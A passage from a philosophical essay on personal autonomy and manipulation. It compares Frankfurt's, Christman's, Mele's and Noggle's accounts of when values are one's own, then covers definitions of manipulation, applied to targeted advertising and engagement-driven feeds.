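The hypnotist's victim can meet each of Frankfurt's conditions. He might want to give his savings to a stranger, want this desire to move him to act, have no reservations about it and care about keeping it, all because the hypnotist arranged it. Requiring a further level of approval would not help, because the hypnotist could implant that too. Hyun (1999) concludes in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires, at any level, cannot guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced them.

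Frankfurt accepted this consequence. Replying to the philosopher John Martin Fischer in 2002, he wrote that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what he did with it. He added that circumstances beyond our control form all of us anyway.

No one controls the psychological make-up they begin life with, so if adults can be free at all, freedom must be compatible with a starting point they didn't choose. It is then hard to say why a starting point created by a hypnotist should be worse for freedom than one created by parents and genes.

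But this argument shows only that some unchosen origins are compatible with freedom. The hypnotist overrode values that his victim already had and could have used to judge the new character, whereas a newborn has no values to override. One can also agree with Frankfurt that the man is responsible for what he does with his new character but disagree about autonomy, denying that he is governing his life by his own values.

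In the 1970s Gerald Dworkin proposed a further requirement, procedural independence. A person must identify with her desires, and nothing may have influenced her identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Christman quotes this as the typical view of the time in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991). On Dworkin's account, hypnosis and deception deprive a person of independence, but true information and rational inquiry do not.

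This gives the right answer about the hypnotist, but mostly because Dworkin put hypnosis on the list. He thought people already draw this distinction in practice, and he admitted that someone still had to spell out the criteria. In 1988 he also dropped the requirement of identification and held instead that an autonomous person has the capacity to ask whether she accepts her motives and to change them if she doesn't. That is a plausible account of an autonomous person, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular value is her own, since she may not yet have used this capacity on that value.

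### The Deferential Wife

A more ordinary person can also pass the endorsement test and still seem to lack autonomy. Thomas Hill described a woman he called the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a more attractive job in another city, she moves willingly and gives little weight to the friends she leaves behind. She doesn't defer in exchange for getting her way on other matters. She tends not to form her own interests and ideals, and when she does, she considers them less important than her husband's. She is happy, and proud to serve her family in what she believes is a woman's proper role.

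Andrea Westlund, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this woman seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference. She wants to do what her husband wants, she wants that desire to move her, and she has no doubts about it, so she is autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Susan Babbitt disagrees, arguing that habitual servility defines the woman's sense of who she is and that the concept of autonomy doesn't apply to such a self.

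A defender of Frankfurt might accept that the wife is autonomous and say that something else is wrong with her life. Hill himself complained that she lacks self-respect, because she doesn't properly appreciate her own moral rights. Inferring that she lacks autonomy merely because we dislike her marriage would confuse governing oneself with choosing correctly.

I'd be too quick, though, to leave the matter there, because her deference is unusually general.

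The Deferential Wife would want to sail if her husband took up sailing, and would give it up if he did. Nuns and soldiers also obey other people, but usually for the sake of something they themselves value. It is hard to find such a value in the Deferential Wife, apart from deference itself.

Hill's description also leaves out how she became like this. She might have grown up in a house where her father hit her for having opinions, or she might have adopted her view of marriage at 35, after living independently and reading a good deal about it. Many people will think her history matters to whether the value is hers, but it can't matter on Frankfurt's account, because her present state of mind may be the same in both cases.

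### Christman's historical test

John Christman made this history part of the definition. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins from the fact that no person is self-made, although we rely constantly on the assumption that people's values are their own. In his other paper of that year, Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

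1. She was in a position to reflect on the processes by which the desire developed.
2. She did not resist its development when she attended to those processes, or would not have resisted if she had attended to them.
3. Her lack of resistance did not depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them.
4. Her reflection, and the set of desires that results, are minimally rational.

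Christman's condition about inhibiting factors stops the regress because it requires only that things such as drugs and emotional stress be absent, so a person doesn't need another layer of approval. It also deals with the case of the hypnotist. The victim would probably have resisted if he had understood what was happening, and if the hypnotist also made him approve of hypnosis, the hypnotist did so by interfering with his ability to reflect.

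"Minimally rational" means that the person's beliefs and desires are not obviously inconsistent. She doesn't need true beliefs or good values. Christman was responding to Isaiah Berlin, who feared that if freedom required correct values, a government could bully people in the name of their "true" selves. An outsider will rarely know enough about someone's mind to use inconsistency alone as an excuse for such bullying.

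Christman's test concerns a person's attitude to how a desire formed, not to the resulting desire. A man may be appalled at the thought of falling in love with his rival's sister, but if he does, the test depends on whether he objects to how it happened.

The test can distinguish people whom Frankfurt's cannot. Christman compares a slave who loses her desire for freedom because of her chains with a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and no longer wants to leave it. Someone then chains the monk's door shut. Both are content in confinement, but the slave's contentment is an adaptive preference, and she would have resisted the way it arose. The monk was content before his door was chained, so the chains did not cause his contentment. Talbert explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that people who hold a historical view of moral responsibility go further and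 say that two psychological twins can differ in responsibility solely because of their histories. A historical account of autonomy likewise implies that such twins can differ in autonomy.

Christman also has a version of the Deferential Wife, a woman whose culture forcefully taught her to be a humble companion to her husband, however unhappy it made her. She moves to a society where women have many opportunities but stays with an abusive husband, even though he tells her she can leave whenever she likes. Christman reports that defenders of positive liberty consider her unfree because her upbringing did not let her reflect on her values "in light of reasonable alternatives".

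The condition about resistance can't support this result by itself, since a thorough upbringing of this kind would produce a woman who approved of it. The result depends on whether she was ever in a position to reflect, and therefore on what counts as a reasonable alternative. Every childhood leaves out most of the ways people live, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. For example, a girl from a devout farming village may have met no atheists, and a girl from a secular city may never have had a serious conversation with a believer.

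In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman revised the test. He had already conceded in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to the philosopher Alfred Mele, that his focus on desires was too narrow, and the new version covers a person's basic values and commitments. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities that she needs to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
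2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. If she reflected on the value critically, at length and in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of its history,
4. she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. No "reflection-distorting factors" constrain this imagined reflection.

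On this account, a person can be autonomous without wholeheartedly embracing her values. A man may find his shyness tiresome but not be alienated from it, because he still regards it as part of who he is. The account fits ordinary people, who usually have some inner conflict.

Quante objects that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation a person may feel and still be autonomous. If even mild alienation ruled out autonomy, the test would be almost as demanding as wholeheartedness. Christman associates deep alienation with being unable to present a settled sense of oneself to others, but if only that counts, the test seems too weak. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous unless someone raises a specific challenge. This fits how doctors and courts usually treat adults and is probably the best policy in practice, but it doesn't settle which challenges are good.

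### Mele's condition on bypassing

Alfred Mele tried not to rely on what a person would think of her own history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, who has thought carefully about her life, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, and when persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses her new life just as fully.

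Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, which include her abilities to assess her values and to revise or strengthen them. He adds that bypassing undermines her autonomy only if it leaves her practically unable to get rid of the new values and she did not arrange it herself. The smoker who hires a hypnotist therefore remains autonomous, as he does on Garnett's account.

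On this account, it doesn't matter whether Beth approves when she finds out what the dean did. This is an advantage over Christman's test, because skilled brainwashers would make sure she approved.

But few manipulators bypass their victims' capacities in this way. The husband in *Gaslight* deceives his wife but leaves her to draw the conclusion herself. Mele would cover this case with a separate requirement, that an autonomous person have beliefs that allow her to deliberate in an informed way. However, a great deal of influence falls between brainwashing and plain deception. It uses true statements and works through the person's own judgment, as flattery and a salesman's well-timed pitch do.

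The examples may be part of the problem. Talbert observes that in the debate about history and responsibility, fanciful cases of conditioning often replace realistic cases of childhood abuse. Nearly everyone agrees about Beth, but that agreement doesn't help much in judging the case of a woman whose mother commented on her weight every day for ten years.

### Benson's student and the upbringing that approves of itself

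Paul Benson objected to Christman's 1991 test with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on acquiring "the right look". The fashion industry's norms are so deeply ingrained in her that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. At thirteen, she might have noticed that she was learning from her magazines to judge girls by their looks, and been grateful for the advice. The same upbringing gave her both the value and the standards by which she would judge how she acquired it. She therefore seems to pass the test, although Benson and many others think she isn't autonomous.

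Christman could reply that the upbringing inhibits the student's reflection. He does say that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if her conditioning was so manipulative that she can't reflect on it clearly. But the student excels in her studies and presumably reflects well about most things. To show that she can't do so about her appearance, we would need evidence other than her reaching a conclusion we dislike. She might, for example, panic or change the subject whenever anyone questions the importance of looks.

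The 2009 version gives him a better reply, since it requires that she would not be alienated after reflecting at length and in a variety of conditions. She might reject the norm after a year among people who never mention her appearance. But a year in new company also exposes her to new influences. If her values change, it will be hard to tell whether she discovered what she really thought or absorbed her new friends' opinions.

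The student also regularly feels bad about herself, which matters because she may sincerely believe that a person's worth doesn't depend on her looks while still judging her own worth that way. Christman's rationality condition could exclude this internal inconsistency without any appeal to feminist values. This seems the strongest reply in her case, but it depends on her being troubled, since a student who had absorbed the same norms and felt fine about them would still meet the condition.

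Finally, Christman could accept that the student is autonomous but say that the fashion industry has wronged her by making her miserable for profit. This protects her from people who want to make her choices for her. But it doesn't explain why she seems to be living by somebody else's standards, which is what made the case interesting.

### The problem of beginnings

Every adult resembles Benson's student in one respect, because she judges her upbringing by standards it gave her. A three-year-old can't reflect on how her values are developing, so her first values can't meet the condition that she was able to. If those values aren't her own and she judges later ones by them, it is hard to see how any of her values could become her own.

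Childhood poses little difficulty for Frankfurt, because on his account a person's history never affects her autonomy. A child is a wanton until she begins to take sides among her desires, and from then on her own attitudes matter. Christman, for whom history does matter, admits that he is describing adults "whose childhoods have not been manipulative and autonomy-inhibiting", and he calls this a highly artificial assumption. He then suggests judging one's earliest traits in hindsight. If he found that his parents had moulded him by methods he objects to, he would not be autonomous with respect to the traits those methods produced. Since he has no such objection to the origins of at least some of his basic traits, he regards those traits as autonomous, even though he had no say in them at the time.

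Hindsight is hard to rely on here because a person judges her childhood using values it gave her. The more successful an indoctrination was, the more warmly she is likely to remember it.

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle argues that we should not require the first self to authorise itself. Until a child has some fairly stable attitudes, she has no self to which an influence could be alien. Her self emerges gradually, and her first core attitudes are authentic because they make up that self. Later changes are authentic if they come about in the right way through her existing self. This explains the difference between parents and the hypnotist quite well, because parents help to create a self, whereas the hypnotist interferes with one that already exists.

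Noggle's solution has an uncomfortable consequence for children who grow up in a cult. If the cult's doctrine formed a girl's first core attitudes, those attitudes are as authentic as anyone else's, while an adult who joined after intensive pressure may have inauthentic ones. Noggle could say that the cult wronged the girl in another way, perhaps by stunting her ability to think for herself. That is reasonable, but it changes the complaint from one about authenticity to one about competence. The solution is also unclear about a fourteen-year-old, who already has a self that can be interfered with but is still forming it.

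In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue that a child's values are authentic or inauthentic only in relation to what she is to become. On their view, adults should instil what she needs to become a morally responsible agent, such as a grasp of moral ideas and some disposition to act on them, and should not instil anything or use any method that would prevent her from becoming one. Teaching her to be honest is compatible with that aim, but conditioning her so that she cannot disobey is not. This distinction is close to Garnett's contrast between Enlightened College and Indoctrination High.

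This approach has the advantage of not relying on a toddler's consent or an adult's memories, and it gives parents and teachers a standard they can use. But it depends on a theory of moral responsibility and on some view about which moral ideas a child needs. The standard may also be too low. Benson's student is fully responsible for how she treats her friends, so her upbringing did not prevent her from becoming a responsible agent, but her concern with her looks may not be her own.

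### Mara under both tests

Mara passes Frankfurt's test in all three versions of her story, since she wants her desire for a lean, disciplined body to guide her and would be sorry to lose it.

She seems to pass Christman's 1991 test as well, because she reflects competently and doesn't object to how she acquired the value. But this result depends largely on how she describes the process to herself. Christman allows any description she is capable of considering, as long as it isn't plainly inconsistent with a true account at a deeper level. "I saw people running and liked the look of it" is true in every version. It doesn't mention that software chose the clips to keep her watching, or that a company approached her when its data suggested she was insecure, but it is consistent with either.

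The 2009 test is harder for version C to pass, because she has to consider an adequate description of the history, which presumably includes the targeting. Learning about it might make her furious and unable to take pride in a discipline that began as a sales technique. She would then be alienated from the value, and it wouldn't be her own. But she might instead laugh and call it the best advertisement she ever saw, and then the value would pass, even though the company had behaved the same way.

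This may be right about ownership, since people sometimes make a value their own after being tricked into it. A man tricked into attending a church meeting, for example, may still be a sincere believer thirty years later. But then we can't use Christman's test to determine whether anyone manipulated Mara. If autonomy requires values that are both her own and free of manipulation, she could meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

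Christman counts emotional stress among the factors that inhibit reflection, so Mara's value fails in version C if she was too upset to think clearly when the company's advertisements reached her. But she could have been equally upset in version A, and her friend might have invited her to the running club because she seemed low. The value would then fail in version A too, though hardly anyone would accuse the friend of manipulation. The company and the friend differ in their aims and in how they used her state of mind, and neither difference is a fact about Mara's mind.

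Mele's condition doesn't distinguish the versions either, because nobody bypassed Mara's capacities for control in any of them. In each version she watched, tried running, liked it and kept going, and she could give it up if she decided to.

### How "manipulation" returns to the definition

Christman's test requires him to specify in advance which influences are bad. He needs to know which factors inhibit or distort reflection, and he assumes a childhood that wasn't manipulative. Hyun is more open about this, since he defines authentic values as ones whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. If we then define manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy, the definitions are circular.

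Christman's best reply is to fill in the list with psychological facts, since he says the relevant factors are those that constrain self-reflection "as a matter of psychological fact". Drugs, exhaustion and panic would be on the list, and psychologists could in principle test for others. Such a list wouldn't mention manipulation and would depend very little on any society's norms.

A purely psychological list would leave out too much, however. A skilled manipulator can lead someone who is sober, rested and calm to the conclusion he wants by choosing which true facts to mention. The list would also include too much. Grief clouds people's thinking, but some people find a religion or a vocation while grieving without having been manipulated. To correct the list, we would have to rely on our view of which influences are manipulative to decide what to add and remove. An individualist who wants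 to exclude what the supplement company did therefore needs a definition of manipulation that doesn't already mention autonomy.

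## Defining manipulation by what the influencer does

A definition of manipulation can break the circle only if we can use it to recognise manipulation without first knowing whether the target is autonomous. Allen Wood proposes that facts about the influence are enough to identify manipulation. If he is right, harm to autonomy can help explain why manipulation is wrong without either definition relying on the other.

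One old idea is that manipulation bypasses the victim's reason, but this excludes too many cases, as Mele's condition did. Nagging a friend or making her feel guilty can be manipulative, even though she can still think about what to do. Under more recent definitions, influence can be manipulative even if it leaves people able to think, but the definitions differ on what is wrong with such influence.

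### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. These conditions don't mention autonomy or what her society regards as normal.

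Secrecy distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and from coercion, which works only if the victim knows about the threat, as when a robber shows a gun. Deception is then one kind of manipulation among several. Someone who wants his partner to clean the house can lie to her that her mother is coming to visit, but he can also exploit her guilt or a bias in her thinking without saying anything false.

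The definition works well for some advertising. A doctor who puts her contact details on a health website isn't manipulating anyone. On this account, a psychiatrist is manipulating people if he shows his advertisements only to those he suspects of being depressed, at the times of day when he thinks they feel worst. Susser and colleagues also use the definition to sort nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because they are in plain view and help people think. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulating customers, because the arrangement works through a bias they don't notice, though she may still be justified.

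A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing fruit can't be manipulative. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the flaw in this argument. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out the closing doors.

A harder problem is that a feature of someone's thinking counts as a weakness only by comparison with good thinking. Susser and colleagues mention following the crowd as a bias, yet a stranger in town who picks the busy restaurant over the empty one is reasoning quite well. Susser and colleagues therefore need a standard of good decision-making, and they take much of it from behavioural economics.

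The more common objection is that people often manipulate one another openly. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, Adams wants a promotion that might go to Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he doesn't hide his reason. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects these cases and adds Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn thirty. She knows exactly why she sees so many advertisements for baby products and that the advertisers want her money, but she still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

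Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide his strategy and failing. That fits some guilt trips, but not Adams, who hides nothing. A possible repair is to require only that the manipulator hide his intentions. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* defends roughly this view. The change accounts for a flatterer whose compliments are obvious but whose purpose isn't, though not for Adams or Zaire's advertisers.

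Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who discovers the trick, even by a lucky guess, hasn't been manipulated. Victims who don't discover it might then seem partly to blame, and governments might try to make the public more alert when they should be restraining the manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples, because "deceive" works the same way. A liar doesn't deceive a listener who sees through him, though he tried to, and nobody infers that the listeners who believed him are at fault.

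### Leading people into mistakes

On another definition, the manipulator's fault is trying to make someone go wrong, whether or not he hides it. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes three "levers" by which one person can control another, belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions further from these ideals.

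Iago can therefore manipulate Othello with a true fact, such as where a handkerchief turned up, because he offers it as evidence of an affair that never happened. According to an old story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire to move towards the door that didn't match any belief he had about where he ought to stand. Manipulation can also be open. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She can see that he is sulking, but she still ends up giving his wishes more weight than they deserve.

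Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, or settled criteria for which emotion is appropriate. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or only for regret. Some of these disagreements are cultural, so a definition based on the correct emotion would require deciding which culture is right. Noggle avoids this by using the influencer's own ideals. Just as a person lies only if she asserts something she doesn't believe, she manipulates only if she tries to make someone fall short of ideals she accepts. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant account of its kind.

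Noggle's definition excludes sincere people, who can still do a great deal of damage. Mike thinks Janice should feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so he believes he is correcting her emotions and, on this definition, isn't manipulating her. A cult leader who sincerely believes that doubt is shameful isn't manipulating his followers either, whatever he does to make them ashamed, but an insincere leader who preached the same sermons would be. That may be a fair way to judge the two leaders, but their followers have gone through the same thing, and a follower who wants to know whether her values are her own has little reason to care whether her leader was sincere.

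### Indifference to reasons

Gorin also imagines a politician who gives voters good arguments, but only because she has calculated that good arguments will win the election. She needn't be leading anyone into a mistake. Klenk still considers her manipulative, because she cares only about whether the arguments work. On his 2021 definition, a person acts manipulatively if she meets two conditions:

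1. She aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. She disregards whether the method reveals to him any reasons he may have to do, think or feel it.

The second condition concerns why the influencer chose the method, not whether good reasons exist. A mother may know that her toddler has excellent reasons to eat his peas and still pretend that the spoon is an aeroplane. She cares about his reasons but not about showing them to him, so she is acting manipulatively. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't regard manipulation as wrong in itself. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he explains that he now calls the fault "indifference" because his earlier word, "carelessness", made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones.

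This definition covers Adams and Zaire's advertisers, however alert their victims are. But it also covers much else, such as a man wearing a suit to a job interview or a shopkeeper playing pleasant music, since probably neither has given any thought to revealing anybody's reasons. Klenk can call all this manipulative without condemning it. But if autonomy is defined as freedom from manipulation, a definition this broad would leave hardly anyone with values of their own. The definition avoids circularity, but most of the influence it counts as manipulation is compatible with autonomy.

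It also requires some view of what counts as a reason. Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator, but Mike might protest that he was revealing a reason, since a daughter has some reason to spare her parents a week of terror, and guilt is how decent people notice such reasons. Settling this would require knowing how far an adult should let her parents' fears decide where she goes on holiday, and people from different families and countries will disagree about that. In his 2024 essay, Klenk leaves what it takes to reveal reasons to further research.

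### Whether manipulation always damages autonomy

If manipulation is defined independently of autonomy, the connection between the two needs an argument. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, accuse Susser and colleagues of treating the connection as true by definition, like the fact that bachelors are unmarried. Klenk and Hancock think any connection has to be established by observation, like the fact that many bottles are plastic. On their view, a researcher who finds that a website manipulates its users would still have to find out whether they have lost any autonomy.

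Klenk and Hancock's main example is Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough, created by a man who prizes autonomy above everything. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have influenced their choices, and prompts them to think again. Cordula eventually drops several old friends, whose company she now finds merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of this and responds well to reasons. She is therefore autonomous on Christman's historical test, and also on a rival account that requires only that a person respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Klenk and Hancock still think the app has manipulated her.

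Klenk's criterion gives little support to the charge of manipulation, because the app's creator seems to hide nothing and designed it largely to show users their reasons. Readers may be uneasy that Cordula has given up so much, but that might show only that she chose badly.

Klenk and Hancock have a better argument, which resembles the regress of endorsements. A manipulator could have intervened at any point in the history of what a person endorses, and an account of autonomy that required that whole history to be free of manipulation would count almost nobody as autonomous. It seems to follow that some autonomous people were manipulated at some point.

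Still, there is a good case for Susser and colleagues' account. They write that manipulation "can lead" people to act for ends they haven't chosen and for reasons that aren't their own, and they allow that it may be a matter of degree. Klenk and Hancock reject this milder reading, partly because they think Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes a failure to make people slow down and reflect. But Susser and colleagues mention making people slow down and reflect when describing what nutrition labels do, not when defining manipulation.

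Susser and colleagues claim that manipulation always carries a harm. If someone secretly steers a man into the healthy habits he always wanted, he no longer understands why he acts as he does. Both sides could be right if this harm is sometimes limited to a single decision. A countdown clock on a website may hurry a woman into buying a toaster and so reduce her control over that purchase, but she is still an autonomous person and may well be glad she bought it.

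### When nobody intends the influence

Any definition of manipulation that requires an intention has trouble with ranking algorithms, which may have none. There is a good reason for the requirement, though. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who looks at her friends' party photographs on a social network called Sharely and begins to find her own evenings dull. Her friend Brandon happens to message her just then to suggest a concert, and she agrees. He caught her at a weak moment, but he didn't know that, so he didn't manipulate her. In another version, Alice sees an advertisement for concert tickets instead of Brandon's message. Sharely's software put it there because users like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing party photographs.

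Graff looks for a manipulative intention in the company, its employees and its software. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for anyone to infer much from them. Individual employees might intend to manipulate users, but perhaps no single employee could foresee, let alone intend, a harm that the company as a whole could foresee. Some people might attribute an intention to the software, but this is so controversial that a critic of social media would be unwise to rely on it.

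Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose that something about a person or machine manipulates people only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. Brandon's message does not meet this condition, since he would have sent it whatever Alice's mood, but the advertisement does, since it appeared partly because people in her mood click on it. Klenk's 2024 version similarly lets a function take the place of an aim. Under that version, a video recommender is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and the goal of revealing reasons plays no part in explaining what it recommends.

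Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues go further in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. They treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as emerging from many people's actions, without any one person having planned it. In the same volume, Barnhill doubts that definitions are the best use of philosophers' time. She would rather find out what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, then ask whether the worry is justified.

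Graff thinks that Pepp's test is often too hard to apply, because nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This seems too pessimistic. We don't need to explain a single output to know that engineers trained the system to get clicks, and an experiment could show whether anxious users see more of certain advertisements. It would be harder to discover whether the software exploits their anxiety or something that merely goes with it, such as being awake at midnight.

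### Graff's argument from risk

Graff would rather not accuse influencers of manipulation. Despite his paper's title, he argues more for a duty not to endanger other people's autonomy than for a right to one's own reasons. He considers an online influence wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. He treats this as a kind of negligence. Similarly, whoever is responsible for exposing people to asbestos has wronged them whatever he intended, even if we don't know whether any particular person will develop cancer.

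Noggle could take the ideals from the influencer. Graff acknowledges that he can't, because his account no longer depends on what the influencer thinks, so he sets his own standard with two conditions on autonomy. A person must be able, often enough, to act for normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of what she does. Someone who visits a dentist to stop her toothache has no good reason to go if the dentist bribed his way through dental school and can't help her. A person's choices must also cohere, often enough, with her commitments and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Skipping French for one concert doesn't matter, but if Sharely keeps reaching her whenever she feels insecure, how she spends her evenings will no longer follow from anything she decided.

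Graff then argues that feeds endanger both conditions. Engineers train the software to increase clicks and time spent, whether or not users have good reasons for clicking. The software also uses data, such as cursor movements, that plausibly reveal people's passing moods. It can therefore target users when their mood makes them easy to influence, or put them in such a mood, without the restraint a considerate friend would show. In an internal document leaked in 2017, Facebook claimed it could tell when teenagers felt anxious or useless, though it denied using this to target advertisements. Graff doesn't claim to have shown how often the harm occurs, and he grants that research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive.

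Graff's first condition depends on what makes something a reason, which he leaves open. Bernard Williams holds that a person has reason to do whatever she would want to do after deliberating rationally. Derek Parfit holds that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, regardless of what anyone would want. Followers of both can therefore accept the condition, but they may apply it differently. A man who neglects his children for a perfect physique may have a good reason to do so on Williams's view but none on Parfit's.

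The coherence condition protects the plans a person already has. It works for Alice, whose feed distracts her from her French, but it is less useful when an influence changes the plans themselves. If a year of party photographs leads Alice to see herself as someone who goes out, concerts will cohere with her commitments instead of French. Graff raises the possibility that feeds reshape people's identities but doesn't pursue it.

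The condition also makes some honest moral appeals look suspicious. Suppose a man has decided, after long thought, to give his money to wildlife charities, and a friend who knows this works on his feelings with a vivid description of starving children. Graff thinks the friend does something at least somewhat wrong. Perhaps so, but people sometimes discover through a vivid description that their plan was a poor one.

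### Whether the idea of manipulation assumes an uncaused will

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a future AI system, so that it could advise people without manipulating them. In 2026 he argued that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistake about the will, and he concluded that he probably wouldn't find such a definition.

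On his account, people ordinarily think of the will as an uncaused source of action. When Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. If they found no one else's will behind the act, they would count it as Ahmed's own.

But wills also have causes, so the better an adviser can predict how Ahmed's desires will respond to what she tells him, the harder she will find it to separate his own desires from those she produced. Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. He also thinks this picture of the will is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. If he is right, a definition that perfectly matched the everyday idea would depend on culture.

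One reply is that we can describe deception without any such will. For example, a man might tell a woman falsehoods or half-truths that will predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves his preferences instead of hers. Every step can have a cause. A related reply is to hold her preferences constant and call advice honest if it truthfully describes how her plans are likely to turn out. Others observe that engineers speak of systems that control for a target, such as a temperature, without supposing that nothing caused the system to have that target. Byrnes answers that an exact concept may overlap with the everyday one without being the same concept.

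This seems right, but it matters less than he suggests. Frankfurt thought people could act freely even if circumstances had shaped them, and none of the definitions in this section mentions an uncaused will. If one of them distinguished manipulation from other influence well, few people would mind that it differed from what they had pictured.

These replies work only when an influence changes someone's beliefs about how to achieve her goals. If advice changes the goals themselves, she no longer has fixed preferences by which to judge it, even if every statement in it was true. This problem remains whatever one believes about free will.

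Byrnes also considers whether an adviser could avoid manipulation by having no stake in what people end up wanting. He rejects this because a good teacher has to care whether her pupils understand, and what they understand will affect what they want. Klenk's criterion fits this case rather well. The teacher aims at an effect, but she chooses her explanations because they show her pupils the reasons, and she would drop one that worked only by charm.

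### Mara, the company and the feed

For Susser and colleagues, whether the supplement company in version C manipulated Mara depends on what she could easily have found out. If a notice beside the advertisement had told her that it was aimed at people who felt insecure, and she had read it and bought the pills anyway, the company would not have manipulated her. On Noggle's definition, it depends on what the marketers believed. A marketer who thinks her insecurity is groundless manipulates her by appealing to it. One who sincerely believes that unfit people ought to feel insecure may not be manipulating her, even if he runs the same advertisement. Klenk would call both marketers manipulative if they chose the advertisement only because it sold well.

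In version B, nobody intended Mara to value a lean body, so the feed doesn't manipulate her into it on Susser's definition or Noggle's. Klenk's later definition applies to the feed, but mainly to how it gets her to watch, since that is the ranking's purpose. Her new value may be a side effect. However, people who come to care about their bodies may also watch more fitness clips. The training could then have favoured clips that make viewers care, and the change in Mara's values would be part of the reason she saw them. That could count as manipulation under Pepp's test even if nobody at the company knew about it. Whether the feed manipulated Mara may therefore depend on whether its training favoured such clips, which no one has checked.

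Graff can criticise the feed without such a fact, provided that the company could have predicted the risk. But Mara's training now coheres with her plans, so he would have to argue either that the feed disrupted her earlier plans or that she has no good reason to want the body she wants. The second argument needs a theory of reasons, and the obvious theories differ on whether she has a good reason.

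In version A, the friend seems innocent on most of these accounts. But under Klenk's definition, the friend acts manipulatively if they hate running alone and would use any method that worked to get Mara to the club. A marketer who picked each claim because he thought it showed her a real reason does not act manipulatively.

None of these definitions mentions autonomy, but each relies on an outside standard. Susser and colleagues' definition requires a view of sound decision-making, and Klenk and Graff's requires a view of what people have reason to do. Only Noggle's requires neither, because it uses the influencer's own ideals, which he will have acquired from his culture and upbringing.

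The definitions also apply to what the influencer does, not directly to the value that results. Klenk points out that he has defined manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. The company in version C could have acted manipulatively without any effect, because Mara might have taken up running that spring anyway. To find out whether the advertisement gave her the value, we would need to know what she would have valued without it.

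## Comparing a person's values with an uninfluenced baseline

On one view, an influence is illegitimate if it makes a person's values develop differently than they would have without it. Applying this test to Mara means comparing her values with those she would have had if she had never seen the company's advertisement. The test requires neither a list of bad methods nor knowledge of what the influencer was thinking.

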